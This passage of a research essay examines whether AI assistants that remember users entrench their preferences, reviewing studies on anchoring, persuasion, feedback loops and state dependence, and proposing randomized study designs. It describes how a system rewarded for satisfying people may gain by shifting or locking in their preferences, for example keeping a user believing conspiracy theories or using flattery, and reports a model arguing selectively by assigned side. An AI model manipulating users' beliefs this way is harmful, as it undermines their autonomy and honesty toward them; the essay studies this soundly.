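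In another experiment, 61 people rated jokes alongside real predictions that the researchers had raised or lowered by up to 1.5 points. For each point of change, ratings moved by 0.35 points on average. The journal version, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), also reports strong evidence that displayed ratings influence preferences.

A site that treats these ratings as unbiased will overestimate its own accuracy. If a prediction is 1.5 points too high, it raises the user's rating by about 0.5, so the error appears to be only about one point. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019) describes such ratings as contaminating the system's inputs.

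However, an error can fade as the loop repeats. If the site used each new rating as its next prediction and the pull stayed at 0.35, an initial error of 1.5 points would shrink to 0.53, then 0.18, then 0.06. This is an extrapolation, because people in the experiment rated each joke only once. It suggests that an error lasts only if something else sustains it, such as a stored first answer that never changes or a user who relies more and more on the system.

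No one seems to have published an equivalent re-rating experiment with a language model that remembers its users. Such a model could influence a person more than a number does, because it can repeat her own words and arguments, or less, because she can read its note and object to it.

### A month of daily conversations

Talking to an AI can make people more likely to choose one again. In two experiments by Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, people said whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The assignment had this effect regardless of which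 partner people had originally wanted, and it must have determined the later preference of about a quarter of participants.

Shi and colleagues call this path dependence. It may not be entrenchment, because people found the AI more supportive than they had expected, which gave them a reason to choose it again. But each person had tried only one of the two partners that day, a randomly assigned one.

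The researchers also ran a longer study with OpenAI. For 28 days, people talked to ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. One group chose its own topics, another followed personal daily prompts, and a third followed non-personal ones. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could name both an AI and a human. The analysis covers 981 people.

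| Conversation topics | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6%, 43.2% | 82.6%, 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9%, 34.4% | 80.5%, 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2%, 19.0% | 83.1%, 81.6% |
| All participants | 25.4%, 31.9% | 82.1%, 76.5% |

The study had no group without an AI, but it did compare conversation topics. Daily use did not make people more willing to confide in an AI if they talked to it only about impersonal things.

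In the table, the personal group was already 11 points more willing to choose an AI than the non-personal group before the month began. This is a warning sign, because random assignment rarely produces such a large gap between groups of this size. Dropout is a likely cause, since 2,539 people had enrolled and not all of them finished. People who disliked telling an AI about themselves may have been especially likely to leave the personal group. Shi and colleagues adjust for initial preferences, but those who left might also have reacted differently to the month.

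The reported test statistic for the rise from 25.4% to 31.9% implies that about 28% of participants gave a different answer about AI at the end, with roughly 17% moving towards it and 11% away, so their preferences were far from locked in. The study did not vary whether ChatGPT remembered earlier conversations, so it tests the effect of repeated use and not of stored answers. It also had no follow-up after day 28.

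It still matters for lock-in, because other people offer fresh judgment. If Ruth takes her doubts about the job to the assistant instead of her sister, the assistant can store more of her answers, and she is less likely to hear from someone who remembers her saying something different. People whose feelings the AI validated more often were also more likely to prefer an AI at the end. But the preference may have led to the validation, since people who like confiding in an AI give it more feelings to validate.

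### When an assistant and its users learn from each other

A similar loop can affect a whole population if developers train new versions of an assistant on what its users write. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that this loop will eventually lead people to settle on false beliefs with great confidence. They also use the term "lock-in", but to mean a set of ideas becoming dominant and persistent in a population.

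In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity. In every round, each of them gets a new, imprecise measurement. The AI also takes in each person's current estimate with a degree of trust λ₁, and each person takes in the AI's with a degree of trust λ₂. A trust of 1 means accepting the other's estimate as being as precise as claimed, and 0.1 means counting it as a tenth as precise. The people treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence although it already contains their own, so they count the same evidence again. Each trip around the loop multiplies this recycled evidence by

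(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

If the product is below 1, the recycled evidence dies away and everyone arrives at the truth. If it is above 1, the recycled evidence grows exponentially, while new measurements add only a fixed amount per round. Early errors then outweigh everything people learn later. With 100 people, a trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough to push the product above 1.

For Ruth and an assistant that learns only from her, the product is λ₁ × λ₂. It exceeds 1 only if at least one side gives the other's estimate more weight than its own. Ruth might do this if she thinks the assistant's summary is more objective than her own view. Each repetition would then make the note seem better supported, and w in the earlier model would rise gradually towards 1.

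Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, each assigned an opinion and told how much to trust a supposed expert. The expert's views came entirely from the group. On all four topics, opinions ended up close together near one extreme. The simulation shows that the loop can work in principle. However, the copies received no new evidence about the topics, and nobody knows whether people would defer the same way.

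Qiu and colleagues' evidence about people comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. They could test three dates when the site switched to a new model version, and the trend in variety turned downwards on each. Most other influences change gradually, so the researchers take the sudden turns as a sign that the new versions had an effect.

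Even if the new versions did reduce variety, the feedback loop may not be the reason. A new version also differs in style, ability and what it refuses to discuss, any of which could change what people write about. Qiu and colleagues say they do not know why the drops occurred, and that another change at about the same time could have distorted the results. Over the year, variety in moral, political and religious ideas fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. Among the most active 1% of users, all six estimates pointed to less variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

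The data also show little about whether individuals became more settled in their preferences. A group's messages can become more alike even if its members often change their minds, and people can write about fewer subjects without holding firmer opinions on any of them.

### Rewards for steady preferences

A developer could unintentionally reward an assistant for locking preferences in, for example by scoring it on how well it predicts a person's next answer from her last one. In the small model, the variance of the prediction error is 1.5 when people judge afresh and 0.06 when they give a weight of 0.8 to their old answer. The assistant could therefore cut this variance by 96% by reminding people of their old answers, without learning anything more about what they want.

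Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse systems that developers reward for satisfying people. Common training methods represent what a person wants by a fixed reward function, which scores each thing the system does. Carroll and colleagues let the scores depend on the person's state of mind, which the system can change. This state, written θ, includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The developer then has to choose whether to use the scores of the person as she was at the start or as she is at each moment.

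One option is to add up the scores that the person would give at each moment:

total reward = Σ R_θₜ(what happens at time t)

In one example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, so the first exposure scores −100. It also makes him a believer, and each later exposure scores +100. After three exposures the total is +100, so the system scores highest by converting him and keeping him converted.

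Learning Bob's preferences once and using those scores throughout removes the system's incentive to give him new preferences, but it can create an incentive to preserve the old ones. If he already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, its best strategy is to keep him believing them, and to win him back if he starts to doubt. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking Bob again later would not necessarily help, since a person kept in the same state of mind will probably express the same preference and so appear stable to a researcher.

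Incentives do not always favour stable preferences, because a system rewarded from moment to moment may gain by first changing a person's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy, and only then keeping them fixed. Having an incentive also does not mean that a system will act on it. Carroll and colleagues use simple invented cases, and a system whose training rewards only the outcome of a single conversation cannot learn a strategy that takes months to work. It can still learn methods that work immediately, such as flattery.

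### Remembering a person's reasons

Storing what people say can also help them keep to a considered preference. Some of the Dallas participants, for instance, may have returned to their old views only because they had forgotten good arguments. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. If she made the first request after careful thought and the second because she was hungry, the first is the better guide to what she would want on reflection.

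The small model supports this reply. Suppose a person thinks carefully the first time, so that the error in her first answer has a quarter of the variance of the error in a later snap judgment. Then 0.8 is exactly the right weight for the first answer. Her second answer correlates with her underlying preference at 0.91, compared with 0.71 for the snap judgment alone. The retest correlation is 0.98, the same as when the first answer should have had no more weight than the second, so the retest cannot show whether the earlier answer should have had so much influence.

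If the assistant notes only that "Ruth prefers small firms", she can't check whether her reasons still hold. A better note would record that she prefers B because she wants to plan her own work, that she finds the lower salary a serious drawback, and that she would reconsider if the firm changed hands. If the owner then sells the firm, the note can remind her to reconsider. It should also record which reasons the assistant suggested, since Ruth may later mistake them for her own. Even an accurate note can entrench her choice if it contains only arguments for B.

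Alice's second request could also be the better one, if she has found that the diet makes her miserable and does little for her health. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose scores should count when preferences change. Each either permits influence people would object to or is so cautious that the system often does best by doing nothing. An assistant can avoid part of the problem by asking for a fresh answer before it shows the old one. Ruth could then compare two separate judgments and, if they differed, look at the reasons for each before deciding which to keep.

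## Study designs that separate consolidation from entrenchment

To tell consolidation from entrenchment, researchers have to change something that should affect Ruth's choice under only one of the two explanations. They could vary which job the assistant describes first, take the assistant away, give her a strong reason against her choice, or change a fact she based it on.

| What researchers change | If the preference has consolidated | If it is entrenched | How the result can mislead |
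|---|---|---|---|
| Which job the assistant opens with | About the same share choose A under either opening | The share choosing A depends on the opening | Assistants with a shared bias will agree |
| Access to the assistant and its notes | People keep their choice and can still explain it | The choice weakens if the notes kept it up, but lasts if habit or a first decision fixed it | People may forget good reasons that the notes preserved |
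| A strong reason against the choice | It moves more people than a weak reason does | Strong and weak reasons move equally few people | Someone who holds firm may already have weighed the reason |
| A fact behind the choice | People who relied on that fact tend to switch | People keep the choice and find another reason for it | Some people had several good reasons from the start |

The best thing to vary first is the opening of a conversation, such as the order in which an assistant describes two jobs. That order gives people no reason to prefer either job, so if it still affects their choices a month later, those choices are path dependent.

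### Changing only the opening

Suppose researchers study 1,200 final-year students whose university offers them a year's work in either job A, which pays more, or job B, which gives them more say over what they do. The students will get the job they pick, so they have something at stake.

1. The students say which job they would take, how sure they are, and how much salary, travel and independence matter to them.
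2. A computer randomly assigns 400 of them to an assistant that opens with A, 400 to an assistant that opens with B, and 400 to a written exercise. The two assistants use the same model, facts and instructions, except for one line that names the job to discuss first.
3. The written exercise asks the same questions and takes as long as the conversations. Half of the forms start with A and half with B.
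4. For a month, nobody can use the assistant or see its summaries or their own earlier answers.
5. An interviewer who does not know the students' groups shows them both jobs side by side and asks them to choose again. Only then does the interviewer ask for reasons, argue against the choice or change a fact.

The forms need versions in both orders because a written list can also favour whatever comes first. If coming first shifts choices by 10 percentage points on the forms and by 30 in the conversations, the conversations add 20 points to the ordinary order effect.

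Students whose preferences are measured beforehand may later repeat an answer just because they gave it. The researchers could test for this by letting a random half of the students skip the first choice. Yoon and Fong found some evidence that an extra measurement does little harm. They had some participants price the products again after one week, and this made no detectable difference to how strongly the random number affected their prices in the final session. However, the margin of error on that comparison was larger than the anchoring effect itself.

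The career trial that Nepal and colleagues analysed comes closest to the written exercise in step 3, since both of its groups answered nearly the same questions. Nepal and colleagues note that people tend to treat a machine that talks like a person, so ignoring its question can feel rude. Any difference between an assistant and a form may therefore come partly from social pressure to answer rather than anything the assistant explains.

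The opening each student gets has to be assigned at random, even if starting with the job she likes less might broaden her view. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used participants' initial views to assign arguments in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. In their study, 53 young adults in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were on a 9-point scale. The chatbot argued for leniency if someone's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. The direction was random only when the rating was exactly 5. Ratings in the lenient condition fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and were 6.8 two weeks later.

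High ratings tend to fall on a second measurement anyway, because some were high through error. The average first rating was about 6.1, so if the ratings had a reliability of 0.70, an average of 7.5 would fall to about 7.1 without any persuasion. The scenarios that participants did not discuss in moral terms showed no such change, but their average rating began near the middle of the scale, where rises and falls can cancel out. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out this explanation, and ratings among the 26 people whom the chatbot pushed towards strictness rose from 3.2 to 4.4, which is more than error of that size would produce. Randomizing the direction for everyone would have made the further analyses unnecessary.

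Shi and colleagues randomized the starting point, as a study of consolidation must, by assigning people to talk to an AI or a human regardless of which they had asked for. But they asked about future preferences immediately afterwards, without the month's delay that such a study also needs, and they acknowledge that the gap of about 25 points may reflect recency.

### The same retest rate, with and without a gap

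Suppose all 1,200 students return, and 90% of those in each group repeat their choice. The results could still look like either of these.

| | Choose A after the assistant opened with A | Choose A after the assistant opened with B | Repeat their choice after a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| First scenario | 55% | 54% | 90% |
| Second scenario | 70% | 40% | 90% |

In the second scenario, the opening determined the choice of at least 30% of students. To see why, sort the students by what they would choose under each opening. Some would choose A either way, and some would choose B either way. Others would follow the opening and take whichever job came first. A few might go against it and take the other one. Then

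share choosing A when A comes first = always A + follow the opening

share choosing A when B comes first = always A + go against the opening

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

gap = follow the opening − go against the opening

The students whose choice depended on the opening are those who follow it plus those who go against it. If nobody goes against it, exactly 30% of the sample follow it. If 5% go against it, 35% must follow it to produce the same gap, so the opening affected the choices of 40%. The gap is therefore the minimum share of students whose choice depended on the opening, and with these figures the actual share could be as high as 90%.

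The 95% margin of error with 400 students per group is

1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30/400 + 0.40 × 0.60/400) = 0.066

or about 7 points, so the gap is probably between 23 and 37 points. In the first scenario, the gap of 1 point also has a margin of about 7, and the data would fit anything from −6 to 8. To reduce that margin to 2 points, the researchers would need about 4,800 students per group.

The second scenario also shows that the retest rate is a poor measure of path dependence. Only 10% of the students in each group changed their answer during the month. Even if all of them were among the 30% whose choice depended on the opening, the remaining 20% repeated a choice they would not have made after the other opening. At least 20 of every 90 stable answers, or 22%, were therefore path dependent.

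That doesn't necessarily show poor thinking, because a student who found the two jobs nearly equal might have weighed everything carefully and let the opening break the tie. The researchers could check by raising A's salary slightly at the retest, as with Ruth's close call. If the gap hardly shrinks, the opening has probably given people firm preferences for different jobs.

A small gap can hide influence too, because students who follow the opening cancel out those who go against it. Suppose half of the students leaned towards A at the start, and 80% of them choose A when the assistant opens with A, but 60% when it opens with B. The other half leaned towards B, and 30% of them choose A when the assistant opens with A, but 48% when it opens with B, perhaps because some resent having A put first. Overall, 55% of students choose A when the assistant opens with A and 54% when it opens with B,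 as in the first scenario, but the opening changed the choices of at least 20% of the first half and 18% of the second, or 19% of all students.

The main reason to measure preferences beforehand is to check whether opposite effects in different subgroups cancel out. Shi and colleagues' experiments showed no sign of this, since the assigned partner pulled later preferences in the same direction whether people had first asked for an AI or a human. Researchers should choose the subgroups before they see the results. Small gaps arise by chance in any subgroup, and because the calculation ignores their direction, dividing the sample finely enough would make the initial assignment seem influential even if it had no effect.

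### When the assistants agree

If 55% of students choose A after one assistant and 54% after the other, both assistants may have pushed them towards A. They use the same model, and its training may lead it to talk about salary whichever job it describes first. If only 35% of the students who did the written exercise choose A, the conversations have moved about 20% of students towards A, and comparing the two openings would not reveal this. Using a model from another company may not help either, since the three that Rahman and colleagues tested all shifted people's values the same way.

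An experiment on opinions about feminism shows why the self-guided group matters. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in Britain whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10. Most then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The researchers told one version of the model to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough and another that it had gone too far, and they gave a third no position. A control group recorded their own views without talking to an AI.

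Compared with the control group, people moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" after talking to the first version and 0.38 points towards "too far" after talking to the second. The third version had no assigned position, but it moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough". Without the control group, a researcher might have used the third version as the neutral baseline and mistaken its influence for the effect of reflection.

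The recording was short, so part of these differences could come from spending longer on the subject. Frantzi and colleagues also measured opinions only right after the conversation. A shift away from the control group does not prove that the model was biased, because people may have heard good arguments they had not thought of. Frantzi and colleagues suggest that coherent arguments for "too far" may be scarcer.

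Their transcripts also show that the model argued differently depending on which side it was told to take. When it argued for "not far enough", it addressed the reasons of 83% of the people who disagreed with it. When it argued for "too far", it did so for only 25% and more often changed the subject. In the job study, the researchers should also check how much each assistant said about each job and how well it answered the students' points. If only the assistant that opens with A spends twice as long on A, the extra time is part of how the opening influences students, but if both do, they probably share a bias.

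The researchers could not rely on asking the students whether the assistant had swayed them. Participants in the feminism study found all three versions about equally persuasive, although the versions had shifted their views by different amounts and in different directions. Participants in Teng and colleagues' experiment rated the chatbot meant to change their judgments as no more convincing than the one that was not.

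To judge whether a shared push towards A was justified, the researchers could ask one person who favours A and another who favours B to write the best case for each job. A new group would read both cases without talking to an AI. If this group ended up near 55%, the assistants had probably supplied reasons that the written exercise left out. If it stayed near 35%, the researchers would have reason to suspect that the assistants' push was unjustified, though the two writers might also have missed something.

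### Taking the assistant away and arguing back

A month without the assistant removes any influence that depends on its notes. But if a student keeps her choice, it still may not have consolidated, since imprinting and habit can also last without the assistant. If she drops it, she may only have forgotten her reasons. A better test would compare three groups of people who have used the assistant for some time. The first group would keep the assistant's notes, the second would lose them, and the third would see notes of the reasons for and against each job but no record of their choices.

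If people keep their choice only when the notes show their earlier answer, the assistant has probably entrenched it. If they keep it just as often when they see only the reasons, the notes may be helping them remember why they chose it. This comparison works only if the notes cover both jobs fairly.

Lock-in builds up through repetition, so a single conversation may not produce it. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) had people play five rounds of a game, after randomly assigning them to an AI that always predicted they would take one box or to one that always predicted they would take two. A study of lock-in could similarly have the assistant open with the same job every week, then drop that opening and see whether its effect fades.

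Rahman and colleagues' final dilemma, which participants faced without an AI, was in effect a short withdrawal test, though only of their general priorities.

Responses to counter-arguments are harder to interpret. Suppose an interviewer tells Ruth that small firms go out of business more often, and she still says B. She may be stubborn, or she may have thought about this weeks ago and decided that she could easily find another job. Her response to a single argument doesn't show which. The interviewer could instead give some people a strong argument and others a weak one of the same length, such as a complaint about the small firm's logo. People are responding to the quality of the reason if 30% switch after the strong argument and 5% after the weak one, but not if about 10% switch after each.

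Even then, a group that has used an assistant might seem unresponsive because the assistant had already raised the strong argument. The researchers would have to search the transcripts and choose an argument that had not come up. They could also ask Ruth in advance what would change her mind. If she says she would change it if the small firm were being sold, but stays with B after hearing that the owner plans to sell, she should be able to explain why her earlier answer was wrong.

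Skilled persuasion can move people whose preference was sound, so switching sides doesn't prove good judgment either. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that an AI's effect fell from 12.9 percentage points right after the conversation to 1.9 at a later follow-up. An interviewer who counted switches on the day would have greatly overestimated how many people had changed their minds for good, so researchers also need to retest responses to a counter-argument later.

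Changing a fact is useful because Ruth can say beforehand whether it matters to her. The interviewer could pair the earlier example of strict supervision at the small firm with a change that should make no difference, such as moving the office to another floor. If neither affects her choice, she may have stopped looking at her reasons, or B may be so much better for her that she would choose it even with strict supervision. To find out which, the interviewer can also lower B's salary in steps until she switches.

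### Who is left at the retest

An assistant can affect who keeps a choice, so assistant users who kept theirs may differ from form users who kept theirs even if the assistant has not changed anyone's reasoning. Comparing the reasons given by only these two groups can therefore mislead researchers about whether the assistant improved people's reasoning. The comparison suggested earlier for the career trial has this flaw because it includes only people who had kept their goals.

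Suppose that 240 of the 400 students in each group can give good reasons for their choice, and all of them repeat it. Of the other 160, half repeat their choice after the written exercise, but all of them do so after talking to an assistant that only entrenches choices. Among students who repeated their choice, 240 of 320 (75%) in the written group can give good reasons, compared with 240 of 400 (60%) in the assistant group. The assistant group's percentage is lower because it includes 80 more students who repeated a choice without good reasons, not because the assistant made people worse at reasoning.

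To avoid this, the researchers should count everyone they assigned, including those who changed their answer. They could then report two shares of each group. The share who repeat their choice and can defend it is 60% in both groups here. The share who repeat it but can't defend it is 20% after the written exercise and 40% after the assistant.

Dropout causes a similar problem. Suppose that, of 1,000 people, 750 would repeat their answer and 250 would change it. If 10% of the first group and 70% of the second drop out, 675 people repeat their answer and 75 change it. The share who repeat their answer rises from 75% to 90% with no assistant involved. Losing a quarter of the sample in this way is not unusual. In one of Yoon and Fong's studies, 29% of participants did not return after a week.

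Dropout can also distort estimates of an anchor's effect. In a pilot study, Yoon and Fong invited 141 students back for a third session after two to five months, and 55 took part. Those 55 had shown slightly stronger anchoring in the earlier sessions than the full group, so their results alone would have made the effect look larger.

Researchers often check whether participants who dropped out resembled those who stayed. Teng and colleagues found that the six participants who missed the follow-up had given similar first ratings to the others. This is somewhat reassuring, but with six people only very large differences would show up. The comparison also does not show whether the chatbot had influenced those six more or less than it influenced the others.

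A stricter check is to assume the worst about everyone missing. In Shi and colleagues' two experiments, 70.1% of the AI group and 45.5% of the human group chose an AI for the future, but these figures leave out people with unusable data, for instance because one partner had sent fewer than three messages. The exclusions removed about 11% of the AI group and about 22% of the sharers in the human group, assuming half the people in that condition were there to share an experience and half to listen. If everyone missing from the AI group would have chosen a human, and everyone missing from the human group an AI, the figures would be about 62% and 58%. The AI group's figure would still be higher, but the gap would be small enough to be due to chance. Such extreme dropout is very unlikely, so the check mainly shows how much a result depends on the people who are missing.

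*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that people who had talked to an AI and people who had talked to a human returned at similar rates. The AI's advantage in changing attitudes also held up when the researchers gave more weight to returning participants who resembled those who did not return, and when they calculated bounds of this kind.

### When researchers cannot randomize

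Often the only data are records of what people chose. A careers site's records might show that users who picked independent jobs last month tend to pick them again this month, but the site did not control what anyone saw first. These users may already have had a lasting taste for independence, or picking such a job once may have made them more likely to pick it again.

Economists call the effect of a past choice on later ones *state dependence*. Heckman's *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (1981) distinguishes true state dependence from spurious state dependence. It is true if an otherwise identical person would behave differently without the earlier experience. It is spurious if the past only appears to matter because people differ in lasting ways that the data leave out.

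He explains the difference with urns. Each user has an urn, and drawing a red ball means choosing an independent job. Half of the users have urns with 80% red balls and the other half have urns with 20%, which represents a lasting difference in taste. Users put each ball back, so the contents never change. Of the users who draw red once, 68% draw red the next time, because most of them have the redder urns.

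Suppose instead that each user starts with eight red and eight black balls, and after each draw puts the ball back with nine more of the same colour. Someone who draws red then has 17 red balls out of 25, so the chance of drawing red again is also 68%. Here the first draw has changed the odds of the second, but we can't tell this population from the other with only two choices per person.

Longer records may not help. Users in the second population gradually settle at different shares of red, but a population with the right spread of unchanging urns would produce every possible sequence of draws exactly as often as the second population does. In Heckman's example, only red draws add balls, which makes the two explanations easier to separate. Unchanging urns produce black then red as often as red then black. If each red draw instead adds nine red balls to the urns above, black then red will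 occur 25% of the time and red then black only 16%.

Heckman applied these ideas to married women's employment. Of 198 women aged 45 to 59, 165 either worked in every year from 1968 to 1970 or in none of them. To estimate how much past work mattered, a researcher could fit an equation to each woman's record:

d(i, t) = φ(i) + δ × (number of earlier years in which she worked) + U(i, t)

Here d(i, t) is 1 if woman i works in year t and 0 otherwise, φ(i) is her lasting tendency to work, δ is the effect of each earlier year of work, and U(i, t) is chance. Women who are more inclined to work will also have worked more in the past, so if the researcher gives everyone the same φ, the estimate of δ will include the effect of that inclination. Heckman found that poor control for such differences greatly overstated the effect of past work. With better control, he still found some effect among these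 older women but only weak evidence of one among women aged 30 to 44.

The method therefore needs repeated records of the same people and a separate φ for each of them. Estimating each φ from short records introduces its own bias. The researcher also has to account for choices made before the records began, because a person's first recorded choice is rarely the first she made. Heckman predicted the women's earlier work experience from other information about them.

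These designs also require a correct assumption about how tastes change. Heckman tested the common assumption that each person has a permanent tendency plus unrelated yearly fluctuations, and found that it did not fit the data. The unmeasured influences on a woman's choice correlated at about 0.92 from one year to the next and 0.85 over two years, so they drifted slowly. A researcher who wrongly assumed a permanent tendency could misestimate the effect of past choices. The same risk applies to the careers site, where a user's interest in independence may grow over several months for reasons unrelated to what she picked before.

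An accident can sometimes replace the missing randomization. Suppose a technical fault made the site list large firms first for some users during one week, regardless of their tastes. Three months later, the site could check whether these users still chose large firms more often than other users did, much as in the study of the 1,200 students.

Neither the accident nor a good estimate of δ would show whether the past choice gave people a reason to repeat it. A woman who has worked for several years may keep working because she has gained skills and earns more, and a user who tried an independent job may have found that she likes it. Heckman's true state dependence includes both, along with habit. The site would still have to ask its users what they had learned and see whether they would choose differently if that turned out to be false.
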